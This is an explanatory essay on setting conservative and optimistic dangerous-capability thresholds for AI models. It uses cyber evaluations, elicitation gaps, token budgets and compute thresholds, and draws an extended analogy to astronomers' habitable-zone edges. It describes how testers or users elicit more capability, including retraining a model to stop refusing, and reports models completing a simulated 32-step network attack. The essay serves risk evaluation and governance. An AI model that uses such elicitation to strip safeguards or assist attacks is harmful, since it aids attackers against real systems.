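# Conservative and optimistic thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities, and where to set a threshold that moves

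## What is a dangerous-capability threshold, and why would anyone want two?

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which the model's developer must take extra precautions. The developer or a regulator sets this level in advance. The abilities are those that could contribute to large-scale death or damage, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. AI companies began publishing safety policies that address such abilities in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, compares twelve of these policies and finds capability thresholds in nine. California now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers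 of risk.

### Testing a model for cyberattack skill

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make severe harm likely. Suppose a developer about to release a language model worries that customers could use it to break into computer systems. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, advise starting from the decision that depends on the result. The developer then works out who might attack what, which skill those attackers lack, and how much of that skill would be dangerous. In their example, the attacker is a programmer who works inside critical infrastructure but has no security training and lacks the skill to move between machines on the network without setting off alarms.

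A typical test task is small. The tester gives the model code that has a security flaw, and the model passes if it exploits the flaw and returns a piece of hidden text. A suite contains many such tasks, and the simplest score is the share the model solves. Testers also build larger exercises. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, describes a simulated company network in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A complete attack on that network takes 32 steps.

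Such scores can overstate a model's ability. Gekker and colleagues point out that the model may recite a known solution if its training data included the task, and AISI's simulated networks have no defenders. A high score on either kind of test therefore doesn't prove that an attacker would succeed against a live target.

### What a threshold commits a developer to

A test score has no practical effect until someone ties it to a consequence. It helps to distinguish two levels. The danger line is the level of real-world capability at which severe harm becomes unacceptably likely without further safeguards. The trigger level is the measured value at which a developer or regulator must act, such as 20% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test suite.

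No test measures the danger line directly, because it depends on attackers, targets and defences as well as on the model. It also rests on a judgement about how much harm is too much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law sets a lower bar of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage.

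In company policies, a "capability threshold" is usually a verbal description of a level of capability that is close to dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it as the level at which someone with access to the model would be significantly better able to do severe harm than with existing tools alone. The trigger level is the number that stands in for that description so that test results can be compared with it.

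A developer may go ahead with a model below the threshold, and with one above it if adequate safety measures are in place, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). For the cyber model, those measures might include training it to refuse attack requests, watching for misuse, and giving full access only to vetted customers. They would also include guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. A developer that cannot provide the measures has to hold the model back. In METR's comparison of twelve policies, nine set conditions for halting release and eight for halting development.

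### Why a score is only a lower bound

A model's score depends a great deal on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, extra computation and further training that testers or users apply to bring out what the model can do. A tester may reword the instructions, connect the model to software that lets it run commands and see the results, or retrain it so that it stops refusing. Often the easiest method is to let it work for longer. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and testers normally cap the tokens per attempt to keep costs down.

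AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The example is based on real tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the full budget cost around $10.

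The developer with a trigger level of 20% tests its model at two million tokens, records 5%, and releases it without special safeguards. A patient customer with a modest budget then gets 30% out of the same model. The 25 points between the two scores are an elicitation gap, the difference between what a test brought out of a model and what users could bring out of it, now or later. Later use matters because the developer cannot test with tools that people haven't invented yet.

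A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to do so with this set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the method of elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Even a score that stops rising as the token budget grows does not prove that the model has reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the extra computation may be useless for that task, or the design of the test may be holding the score down.

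*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on how a model will score in a particular deployment setting. That can work if the setting is closed enough. For instance, Google DeepMind does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does itself, so its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company's own experience to count as evidence about a model's skill at such research. The framework also acknowledges that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk. A publicly released cyber model is in that position, because a small team tests it under a deadline and then anyone can use it. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what users could get the model to do, unless the testers have good reason to think that nobody will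 elicit more from it than they did.

Careful developers act at a trigger level set below the danger line. The gap between the two is the safety margin, which some call a safety buffer. They leave it because of imperfect elicitation and because of timing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing, distinguishes two ways it can fail: biased estimates of the danger, and delay in noticing that a model has crossed a threshold. Developers test at intervals and then need time to build safeguards, so a trigger level exactly on the danger line would prompt action too late even if the test were perfect.

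### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the moving edge

A trigger level can be a test score or an amount of training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considered a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as one simple way to identify models that might be dangerous. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before the model exists. It has correlated with capability closely enough to be useful, though *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends it at most as a first filter.

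A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable as algorithmic efficiency improves. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. If better methods double it, a developer can match last year's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model with half the operations and stay below the threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* concluded that under a fixed threshold, the chance that a model below it is dangerous rises every year.

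Test scores drift for a different reason. AISI found that success rates rise by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles, a little over five in its illustration. Suppose the gain is exactly five points, the developer always tests at two million tokens, and severe harm becomes unacceptably likely once attackers can get a model to solve 30% of the suite. A real danger line would not be a test score, but the 30% figure can stand in for one.

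If attackers can make good use of eight million tokens, which is two doublings, they get ten points more from a model than the test did, so a model that scores 20% on the test is at the danger line. A year later, attackers have better tools and can make good use of 32 million tokens. That adds another ten points, so a model that scores only 10% is at the danger line. The moving edge, which is the trigger level that corresponds to the danger line at a given moment, has fallen from 20% to 10%, even though the test and the harm are unchanged.

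Real curves will not be this regular. Extra tokens rarely changed results in AISI's field until the models of late 2025, and AISI warns that the effect may not carry over to every kind of task. Elicitation and training compute are also partly interchangeable. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute would have.

### Triggering early and triggering late

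A conservative threshold triggers early, so that only models with strong evidence of safety fall below it. An optimistic threshold triggers late, when danger has been shown or nearly shown. With the moving edge at 20%, a trigger level of 10% would be conservative and one of 20% optimistic. Evaluators also call estimates of ability conservative, but they mean that the estimates err low, which makes models look safer. AISI, for example, calls results from small token budgets too conservative because they understate what models can do.

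An optimistic threshold risks missing a dangerous model, which is then released without the safeguards it needs. A conservative threshold risks restricting a harmless model, and in cybersecurity the people who lose access include defenders, who want to find the same flaws as attackers so that they can repair them. Gekker and colleagues add that people may over time lose trust in an evaluation that is too strict and then disregard it when a real risk appears. Moving the trigger level on a given test reduces one error but increases the other, while a better test can reduce both.

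The drift makes this worse. In the example above, the 10% trigger level is conservative in the first year. In the second year it lies exactly on the moving edge, so it has become an optimistic threshold without anyone deciding that it should.

A developer might want two thresholds because the evidence often does not support a plain yes or no. Below the conservative threshold, the developer can release a model with some confidence, and above the optimistic one it has to treat the danger as real. In between, it can tighten security and keep testing. OpenAI did roughly this with its Astra model in 2026, though it did not use these terms. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced stricter controls because the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. By 1 September, according to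 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had convinced the company that Astra had reached it. If OpenAI had waited for that finding, the precautions would have started 25 days later.

Having two thresholds doesn't settle where to set either one if the score that signals danger falls over time. The developer could lower the threshold as that score falls, set it lower from the start, or leave it where it is. A threshold that follows the score is only as accurate as the latest measurement of it. Setting the threshold low from the start means restricting some models that are harmless today, and leaving it alone means missing more dangerous models as time goes on.

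Astronomers face a similar problem with the habitable zone, the range of orbits in which a planet could keep liquid water on its surface. They estimate a conservative and an optimistic zone for each star, and both move outward as the star brightens. They also work out which orbits will stay inside the zone for a chosen span of time, which is similar to working out what trigger level will still be safe at the next test.

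## How do astronomers draw the habitable zone, and which of its edges move?

Astronomers set the edges of the habitable zone by effective stellar flux (S<sub>eff</sub>), which is the starlight a planet receives divided by the sunlight Earth receives. Earth has a flux of 1, and Venus, which is closer to the Sun, has about 1.9. For a star like the Sun, *Remote Life Detection Criteria, Habitable Zone Boundaries* (Kasting, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2013) gives a conservative zone from 1.01 down to 0.35 and an optimistic zone from 1.78 down to 0.32. The conservative limits come from climate models, and the optimistic limits come from the histories of Venus and Mars.

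A planet inside the zone also needs a suitable atmosphere to be habitable. Mars is inside even the conservative zone today, but its surface is a frozen desert. Life may also exist outside the zone, such as in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. However, no one has shown that such life would change a planet's atmosphere enough for a distant telescope to detect it.

### Conservative limits from climate models

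The inner edge depends on water vapour, a strong greenhouse gas. Warming evaporates water, and the extra vapour causes more warming. On Earth this feedback stops because a warmer planet also sends more heat to space. In a hot, wet atmosphere, though, the vapour blocks so much infrared radiation that the escaping heat levels off at roughly 280 to 295 watts per square metre, even as the surface keeps warming. A planet that absorbs more sunlight than that heats up until its oceans have evaporated. Kasting and colleagues put this threshold, the runaway greenhouse limit, at a flux of 1.04.

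A planet can also lose its oceans without a runaway greenhouse. Once the surface passes about 340 kelvin (67 °C), large amounts of vapour reach the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits the water molecules and the hydrogen escapes to space. This moist greenhouse limit lies at 1.01. Astronomers have used each of the two limits as the conservative inner edge.

At the outer edge, the important gas is carbon dioxide. Volcanoes release it, and rain removes it by weathering rocks. Weathering slows on a colder planet, so the gas builds up and partly makes up for the weaker starlight. But a dense carbon dioxide atmosphere also scatters starlight back to space. Above roughly 8 bar, about eight times the air pressure at Earth's surface, adding more of the gas cools the planet. The maximum greenhouse limit, at a flux of 0.35, is the weakest starlight that can keep the surface at the freezing point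 with the amount of carbon dioxide that warms it most.

To find these values, modellers work backwards. They fix the surface temperature, then compute how much heat the planet would radiate (F<sub>IR</sub>) and how much sunlight it would absorb at Earth's distance from the Sun (F<sub>SOL</sub>). The flux that would balance the two is

S<sub>eff</sub> = F<sub>IR</sub> / F<sub>SOL</sub>

The model behind the values above comes from *Habitable Zones Around Main-Sequence Stars*, by Kopparapu, Ramirez and colleagues (2013). For the inner edge, they raise the planet's surface temperature step by step until it reaches one of the two greenhouse limits. For the outer edge, they hold the surface at 273 kelvin, vary the carbon dioxide from 1 to about 35 bar, and take the lowest flux they find. They recommend stating the limits as flux rather than as a planet's theoretical temperature, because that temperature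 depends on how much light the planet reflects, which differs between the inner and outer edges and from one type of star to another.

A narrower zone than the conservative one is defensible, because the conservative outer edge assumes that carbon dioxide builds up as needed. *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (Bhatnagar, Bolmont and colleagues, 2026) notes that with an atmosphere like Earth's, a drop of only 6 to 9% in sunlight would freeze the whole planet. That would put the outer edge at 1.03 to 1.05 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the average distance from Earth to the Sun, compared with 1.69 AU under the maximum greenhouse limit. However, a large rocky planet that had captured a thick hydrogen atmosphere might stay warm enough as far out as 10 AU.

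### Optimistic limits from Venus and Mars

The optimistic limits rest on two observations about planets and a correction for the younger, dimmer Sun. Venus orbits at 0.72 AU and receives about 1.93 times as much sunlight as Earth. It last renewed its surface about a billion years ago, and by then it had apparently lost any surface water it once had. The Sun was about 8% dimmer then, so Venus received about 1.78 times as much sunlight as Earth does today. Astronomers call this the recent Venus limit.

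Mars orbits at 1.52 AU and receives about 0.43 times as much sunlight as Earth. Channels on its surface suggest that water flowed there 3.8 billion years ago or earlier, when the Sun was about 25% dimmer. The early Mars limit is therefore 75% of 0.43, or 0.32. Without correcting for the dimmer Sun, the limit would be 0.43, well inside the conservative zone.

Venus was already dry at a flux of 1.78, so the zone should end somewhere before that point, possibly long before it. Mars apparently had flowing water at 0.32, so the zone should reach at least that far. But some researchers argue that the Martian channels could have formed without a long-lasting warm climate, and Venus may never have had oceans. *Continuous Habitable Zone Metric for Prioritizing Habitable Worlds Observatory Targets* (Ware and Young, 2025) draws on simulations in which a young planet starts with all its water as steam,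 which never condenses at Venus's distance from the Sun. If that happened on Venus, its dryness is poor evidence of how much sunlight a planet with oceans could withstand.

### Both zones move outward as the star brightens

Starlight weakens with the square of the distance, so a planet's flux is L/d², where L is the star's luminosity relative to today's Sun and d is the distance in AU. Setting the flux equal to one of the limits and solving for distance gives

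d = √(L / S<sub>eff</sub>)

For today's Sun, L is 1, so the moist greenhouse limit is at √(1/1.01) = 0.995 AU and the maximum greenhouse limit is at √(1/0.35) = 1.69 AU. When the Sun had 75% of its present luminosity, every distance was √0.75, or 0.866, times its present value.

| Limit | Zone and edge | Flux | Distance today (AU) | Distance at 75% luminosity (AU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Venus | Optimistic, inner | 1.78 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
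| Runaway greenhouse | Conservative, inner | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Moist greenhouse | Conservative, inner | 1.01 | 0.995 | 0.86 |
| Maximum greenhouse | Conservative, outer | 0.35 | 1.69 | 1.46 |
| Early Mars | Optimistic, outer | 0.32 | 1.77 | 1.53 |

Both zones therefore move. The definitions of the optimistic edges refer to the Sun's past, but astronomers use that history only to calculate flux values, which they put into the same formula as the conservative ones. *A Framework for Relative Biosignature Yields from Future Direct Imaging Missions* (Tuchow and Wright, 2020) plots both pairs of edges over the life of a Sun-like star, and both move outward.

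All the limits stay almost constant when expressed as the flux of starlight reaching the planet. They depend slightly on the star's colour, because water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb red and infrared light more strongly and scatter blue light more. For a star 100 kelvin cooler than the Sun, the runaway greenhouse limit is only about 1% lower. The limits move in distance almost entirely because the star's luminosity changes. Similarly, the moving edge for an AI model can fall while the danger line stays fixed.

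### The conservative inner edge has also moved between papers

Better models have moved the conservative edges too. In 1993 an earlier version of the Kasting group's model put the moist greenhouse limit at a flux of 1.10, or 0.95 AU. Twenty years later Kopparapu and colleagues updated the model with newer data on how water vapour absorbs light. The new data include many weak absorption lines missing from the old, so the simulated planet absorbs more sunlight and overheats farther from the star. The update moved the inner edge from 0.95 to 0.99 AU, a shift that would take the Sun's gradual brightening about a billion years to produce.

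The update put Earth almost on the edge of a zone it has occupied for billions of years. A year later, the same group corrected an error in its absorption data and found Earth right on the runaway greenhouse limit (Kopparapu, Ramirez and colleagues, 2014, *Habitable Zones Around Main-Sequence Stars*). According to the model, Earth should already have been in a runaway greenhouse. The group saw this as a weakness of the model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air and cannot realistically represent clouds or differences in humidity.

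Three-dimensional models, which simulate the whole globe, moved the inner edge back toward the Sun. In the simulation in Leconte, Forget and colleagues' *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), air rises in the tropics, loses its moisture, and sinks over the subtropics as dry air, which lets heat escape to space more easily. The runaway began only when average sunlight reached about 375 watts per square metre, or 1.10 times today's 341, which corresponds to a distance of 0.95 AU. As the planet warmed, clouds formed higher up and trapped more heat than they reflected, although many researchers had expected thicker clouds to have a cooling effect. Another three-dimensional model put the edge at 0.93 AU.

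In 2014, Kopparapu and colleagues used the result from Leconte and colleagues to set a new conservative inner edge at a flux of 1.107, or 0.95 AU. The distance matches the 1993 figure, but the edge now marks a runaway greenhouse instead of a moist greenhouse. In the three-dimensional simulation, the upper atmosphere stayed too cold and dry for much water to escape, and Bhatnagar and colleagues note that the existence of the moist greenhouse limit is disputed.

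The newest check again uses a single-column model. Haqq-Misra, Wolf and Kopparapu (2026), in *Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative–Convective Equilibrium Climate Model*, found a moist greenhouse limit at 0.970 AU, a runaway limit at 0.966 AU and an outer edge at 1.611 AU. Nobody had independently tested the standard limits with a comparable model in three decades of use. The new distances agree with the 2013 ones to within about 6%, which is good evidence that the older radiation calculations were sound. But we can learn little from this agreement about clouds and dry air, which the new model cannot simulate either.

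Three-dimensional models have not settled where the inner edge lies. On a planet that always keeps the same side facing its star, thick clouds can build up on the day side and reflect enough light to move the inner edge to about twice the flux that single-column models give. *Near the Runaway* (2025) notes that different models of the same planet can also produce different climates. Its simulations suggest that the planet Teegarden's Star b is habitable but only 20 to 40 watts per square metre short of a runaway greenhouse, so the choice of model could determine whether the planet is judged habitable.

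The optimistic limits have been more stable through these revisions than the conservative ones, even though they are less cautious. The recent Venus limit stayed between 1.76 and 1.78, and the early Mars limit stayed at 0.32. Both depend on the planets' orbits and the Sun's history, which better climate models don't change.

### Orbits that stay inside the zone

The continuously habitable zone is the range of orbits that stays inside the habitable zone throughout a given period. If the star brightens steadily, a planet has to be inside the outer edge at the start, when the star is dimmest, and outside the inner edge at the end, when it is brightest. For the Sun's last 3.8 billion years, the conservative version runs from 0.995 AU (today's inner edge) to 1.46 AU (the outer edge when the Sun was 75% as luminous as it is now), which is about two thirds as wide as today's conservative zone. The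 optimistic version runs from 0.75 to 1.53 AU.

These widths depend on assumptions about carbon dioxide. In 1979 the astronomer Michael Hart allowed for the brightening Sun but not for the build-up of carbon dioxide on cold planets, and got a zone of only 0.95 to 1.01 AU, which would make habitable planets rare.

The same formula shows how long a planet will stay in the habitable zone. Earth, at 1 AU, leaves the zone when the sunlight it receives reaches the flux at the inner edge. If that flux is 1.01 times what Earth receives today, the Sun has to brighten by only 1%, which would take a little over 100 million years at the average rate of the past billion years. If it is 1.107 times today's value, Earth has more than a billion years. A 10% disagreement about the edge changes the remaining time by a factor of about ten because Earth is so close to it.

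Tuchow and Wright describe "cold start" planets, which began beyond the outer edge of the habitable zone and entered it as their star brightened. Such a planet may have frozen over completely, and ice reflects so much light that thawing it could take far more starlight than a planet receives at the outer edge. Some simulations suggest that once the ice melted, the planet would go straight to a moist greenhouse and lose its water. As a star ages, the continuously habitable zone narrows and cold starts take up more of the current zone. Tuchow and Wright therefore warn against choosing targets by the current zone alone. Doing so also favours young, bright stars, whose planets have had little time to develop life.

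Ware and Young turn this into a probability. They studied 164 stars on a preliminary target list for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned NASA space telescope, and asked which orbits have spent two billion years in the zone. Life on Earth took about that long to fill the atmosphere with detectable oxygen. Nobody knows a star's exact mass or age, so they drew thousands of combinations of the two that fit the measurements and worked out the two-billion-year zone for each. An orbit's probability is the share of draws in which it qualifies. For the star HD 187013, which is about 2.5 billion years old, no orbit exceeds roughly 80%, because the star is still too young in many draws.

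They then added up the probabilities over all orbits the telescope could separate from the star. The totals peak for stars that are three to four billion years old and similar to the Sun or slightly hotter. Cooler stars change more slowly but have smaller zones, and the hottest stars on the list brighten too fast. The five stars with the highest totals were all in the lowest of the list's three priority tiers. Some have dust or a companion star that would interfere with the view, and planets in the zones of brighter stars are fainter relative to their star.

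Henry, von Hippel and Childs (2026), in *Precise Stellar Age Constraints and Habitable Zone Evolution in Exoplanet Systems*, classified known planets by tracing the optimistic zone back to when each star was 30 million years old. They found that 97 planets had been in the zone the whole time, 37 were cold starts, and nine had spent time too close to the star and had probably dried out. About a third of the planets in today's zone have therefore not always been there. One of the nine, TOI-712 d, was too close only briefly before it returned to the zone, but that may have been long enough to remove all its surface water.

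The sorting is only as reliable as the stars' age estimates, and for HD 114783 the measurements fit almost any age up to 13 billion years. Henry and colleagues also assume that the planets' orbits have never changed, and their sample includes giant planets, where only a moon could be habitable.

### Conservative limits for design, optimistic limits for observation

Kasting and colleagues recommend conservative limits for designing a telescope and optimistic ones for interpreting what it finds. The telescope's size depends on how common Earth-like planets are. The team that studied a design for NASA's proposed Terrestrial Planet Finder wanted to find three such planets on average, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. They assumed that one star in ten has such a planet, so the telescope had to search the equivalent of 30 complete habitable zones, which required a mirror of 8 by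 3.5 metres.

If half of all stars had such a planet, six zones would be enough. The telescope could then observe only the nearest stars, where planets appear farther from their stars in the sky. A mirror can separate a planet from its star only if the angle between them is larger than a few times the wavelength of the light divided by the mirror's diameter, so wider angles allow a smaller mirror. Kasting and colleagues thought a 4-metre mirror might then be enough.

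A generous definition of the zone counts more planets as Earth-like and makes the telescope look more powerful than it is. If the zone extended to 10 AU, astronomers might conclude that every star has a suitable planet and build a telescope too small to find the ones they most want. A planet at 10 AU would also be 100 times fainter relative to its star than Earth is. With conservative limits, the likely mistake is a telescope larger than necessary, which would cost more and perhaps delay the mission by some years. Kopparapu and colleagues also recommended conservative limits in 2013, so that future missions would not be undersized.

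Once the telescope is working, the likely mistake is to ignore a planet that turns out to be habitable. Kasting and colleagues therefore advise examining every rocky planet in the most optimistic zone. But the planning studies that Ware and Young cite allow up to 60 days of exposure for a single target, so astronomers still have to decide which of these planets to examine first.

For the small, dim stars called M dwarfs, the choice between conservative and optimistic limits changes one widely cited planet count by less than the margins of error. Kopparapu's *A revised estimate of the occurrence rate of terrestrial planets* (2013) gives 0.48 Earth-size planets per star in the conservative zone and 0.53 in the optimistic one, counting planets up to 1.4 times Earth's radius. Counting planets up to twice Earth's radius, the figures are 0.51 and 0.61. The two best-known figures, 0.48 and 0.61,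 differ by more because they use different size ranges. An expected count of three planets requires searching six zones at 0.51 planets per star and five at 0.61.

Replacing outdated limits mattered much more. Courtney Dressing and David Charbonneau had applied the 1993 limits, including an outer edge that astronomers have since abandoned, to the same data and got 0.15. *No Evidence for More Earth-sized Planets in the Habitable Zone* (2023) cites a later estimate of 0.33 for the conservative zone, using a slightly different range of planet sizes. It warns that such estimates are sensitive to modelling assumptions because astronomers have detected so few of these planets.

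For Sun-like stars the uncertainty is wider still, with published estimates running from 0.1 to 1.0 Earth-sized planets per habitable zone (Painter, Bowler and colleagues, 2025, *Astrometric Accelerations of Provisional Targets for the Habitable Worlds Observatory*). The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned telescope with a mirror about 6 metres across, is meant to study about 25 such planets. Even if it detected every one in the zones it searched, it would have to search from 25 to 250 zones to find that many.

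Astronomers have largely followed the rule. The 164-star target list used the conservative limits of 0.95 and 1.67 AU from 1993. Henry and colleagues, who were sorting planets already found, chose the optimistic limits to avoid excluding a habitable planet too early.

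## Does the habitable-zone method carry over to AI capabilities?

The main step of the habitable-zone method carries over to AI capabilities. Astronomers define each limit of the zone by how much starlight a planet receives, because starlight heats the planet, and then calculate which orbit receives that much at a given time. AI developers can likewise define a danger threshold by what attackers could do with a model, and then estimate which test score corresponds to it today. Forecasting carries over badly, because astronomers know how a star will brighten, but nobody knows how much more attackers will be able to do with a model next year.

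### From starlight to test scores

The relevant edge of the habitable zone is the inner one, where a planet receives too much light. Moving toward the star corresponds to scoring higher on the test, because a closer planet receives more light and a higher-scoring model is more capable of harm.

| Habitable zone | AI capability |
|---|---|
| Starlight reaching the planet (flux) | Real-world capability for harm |
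| Flux at the inner edge | Danger line |
| Distance from the star | Test score or training compute |
| The star's luminosity | Elicitation gap or algorithmic efficiency |
| Distance of the inner edge today | Moving edge |
| A planet's orbit | The score of a released model |
| Continuously habitable zone | Scores that stay below the moving edge until the next test |

Let D be the danger line, expressed as the share of test tasks that attackers could get a model to solve. Let M be the model's score on the developer's own test, and g(t) the elicitation gap at time t, in percentage points. Attackers can then get M + g(t) out of the model. They reach the danger line when that sum equals D, so the moving edge is

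M*(t) = D − g(t)

In the earlier cyber example, D was 30 and the gap grew from 10 to 20 points in a year, so the edge fell from 20 to 10. A model that scored 15% was five points below the edge in the first year and five points above it in the second, though the model hadn't changed. The same thing happens to a planet when its orbit stays the same and the habitable zone's inner edge moves outward past it. A developer can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

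The astronomers' formula has the same structure. Taking logarithms of d = √(L / S<sub>eff</sub>) and rearranging gives

−2 log d = log S<sub>eff</sub> − log L

The left side measures how close the planet is to the star. The right side is a fixed limit minus a term that grows as the star brightens. A compute threshold fits the pattern too. If reaching the danger line once took C<sub>0</sub> operations and training methods have since become e(t) times as efficient, the edge is now at C<sub>0</sub>/e(t). If efficiency doubles, an edge of 10<sup>26</sup> operations falls to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

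According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European code of practice counts rate limits as part of elicitation, along with tools, prompts and extra computation. The gap widens wherever attackers do better than testers on one of these.

Testers can also narrow the gap by raising their own budget. If they go from two million tokens to the eight million that attackers use, the gap falls from ten points to zero and the edge rises from 20% to 30%. But the model's score rises by the same ten points, so the scale has changed and the model is no safer. A trigger level is therefore meaningful only with a specified test set-up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattack skill, which a model reaches when it completes AISI's 32-step simulated attack. The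 paper fixes both the token budget, at 100 million, and the software around the model. This makes scores comparable across companies and years, but attackers can still improve, so the edge on that fixed test still falls.

The formula simplifies by treating the gap as equal for every model, although AISI found that extra tokens rarely helped models released before late 2025. It also assumes that better elicitation adds points. If elicitation multiplies scores instead, the edge is D divided by the multiplier. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% from a tenfold larger token budget, which would put the edge at 30/1.59, or about 19%. Under the additive formula, if the gap grows to 35 points, the edge falls to −5%. Even a model that solves nothing in the test could then be past the danger line, so the test can no longer clear any model. The developer then needs stronger elicitation,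 or easier tasks that separate weak models from very weak ones.

D itself is only roughly fixed. Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm, which for each type of attack is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. A model's added danger is the total with AI minus the total without it. N depends heavily on who can use the model. For a model like Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, they estimate that a developer would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added damage below a billion dollars a year. They describe their inputs as illustrative, so the figure is rough, but the direction is hard to dispute: D is lower for a model that anyone can use than for one that only vetted customers can. Habitable-zone limits also vary with the star's colour,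 but only slightly. An AI developer needs a separate danger line for each form of release.

### Which way "conservative" points

To apply the astronomers' labels to AI, we have to decide what "habitable" stands for, and here we use "safe to release". A conservative zone is then narrow, so few models count as safe and the danger threshold triggers early.

"Habitable" could just as well stand for "dangerous", since astronomers search for habitable planets and testers search for dangerous models. A conservative zone would then contain only models that testers had shown to be dangerous, so the trigger would come late. Suppose the edge lies somewhere between 10% and 20%, and a model scores 15%. A developer who adopted the conservative limit would restrict the model under the convention used here, but release it under the reverse one.

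Kasting and colleagues recommended conservative limits for telescope design because counting unsuitable planets as habitable could lead to a telescope that is too small. The convention used here guards against the corresponding mistake, which is counting a dangerous model as safe.

The advice to switch to optimistic limits when observing does not carry over to AI, however. Astronomers choosing which planets to examine widen the habitable zone so that they don't miss a habitable one. To avoid missing a dangerous model, testers should instead narrow the safe zone when choosing which models to examine. A conservative threshold therefore suits decisions about both release and further testing. An optimistic threshold makes more sense for actions that do a lot of damage if the alarm is false, such as withdrawing a model that hospitals or security teams already depend on.

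### Changed conditions and corrected estimates

An edge can move because the world has changed or because someone has found a mistake in the old estimate. In astronomy, these causes are easy to tell apart. Haqq-Misra and colleagues list the published outer edges for the present-day Sun: 1.24 AU in 1964, 1.67 in 1993 and 1.70 in 2013. Their own 2026 estimate was 1.61. At its average rate over the past billion years, the Sun's brightening moved the outer edge about 600 metres in those 62 years, and the rest of the change came from corrections, which went in both directions.

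With AI, both kinds of movement can be large and can happen in the same year. Suppose testers find that attackers can get 20 points more out of a model than the standard test does, when last year's estimate was 10 points. If attackers gained better tools during the year, conditions have changed, and last year's estimate was right at the time. If the testers had overlooked tools that were already available, or had run the model with faulty software, the edge was already at 10% last year.

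When conditions have changed, the developer should retest the models it still offers, estimate how fast the gap is growing, and allow for more growth before the next test. When an earlier estimate has been corrected instead, the model that scored 15% was already past the edge when it was released, and so was any other model that passed with a score above 10%. The developer should recheck those models and repair the test. It has no particular reason to expect another ten-point change next year, but it should now allow for larger testing errors.

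A developer that mistakes a correction for drift will extrapolate a trend that does not exist and fail to examine its past releases. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will adjust the threshold only once, and the threshold will go out of date again.

Testers can often separate the causes by retesting last year's model as skilfully as they can, using only last year's tools. If the model now gets the extra points, the old estimate was too low. If it gets them only with newer tools, conditions have changed. Testers also need enough attempts to know whether the score changed at all. Anterola and colleagues report that Mythos Preview first completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and in a later evaluation in six of ten. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals run from 7% to 65% and from 26% to 88%, so chance alone could explain the difference.

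The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) separates the two kinds of movement in its rules for safety margins. Signatories must take into account "capability improvements after the time of assessment", which are changed conditions, and "under-elicitation of model evaluations", which is an error in the estimate. They must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. That requirement helps mainly with changed conditions, because a developer can name a type of tool that would invalidate its case but can hardly name a mistake it has not noticed.

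Company policies contain examples of both responses. In the February 2025 version of its framework, since superseded, Google DeepMind said it might respond to changed conditions by testing more often or adjusting its alert threshold if the rate of progress made its safety buffer inadequate. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company might remove or adjust those safeguards if further tests showed that the model had not passed the threshold. Removing them would be a response to a corrected estimate of the model's ability, and the threshold would stay where it was.

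### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is how predictable the movement is. Stars like the Sun brighten by a few per cent in a billion years, and stellar models describe the process well enough for Henry and colleagues to reconstruct where habitable zones used to be. No comparable theory exists for g(t), which depends on tools not yet invented and can jump when someone publishes a new tool.

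The gap also does not always grow. A developer can narrow it for a model on its own servers by blocking a known technique. When attackers have downloaded a model's weights, they can keep using every technique they have learned, so the comparison with a steadily brightening star fits such models better.

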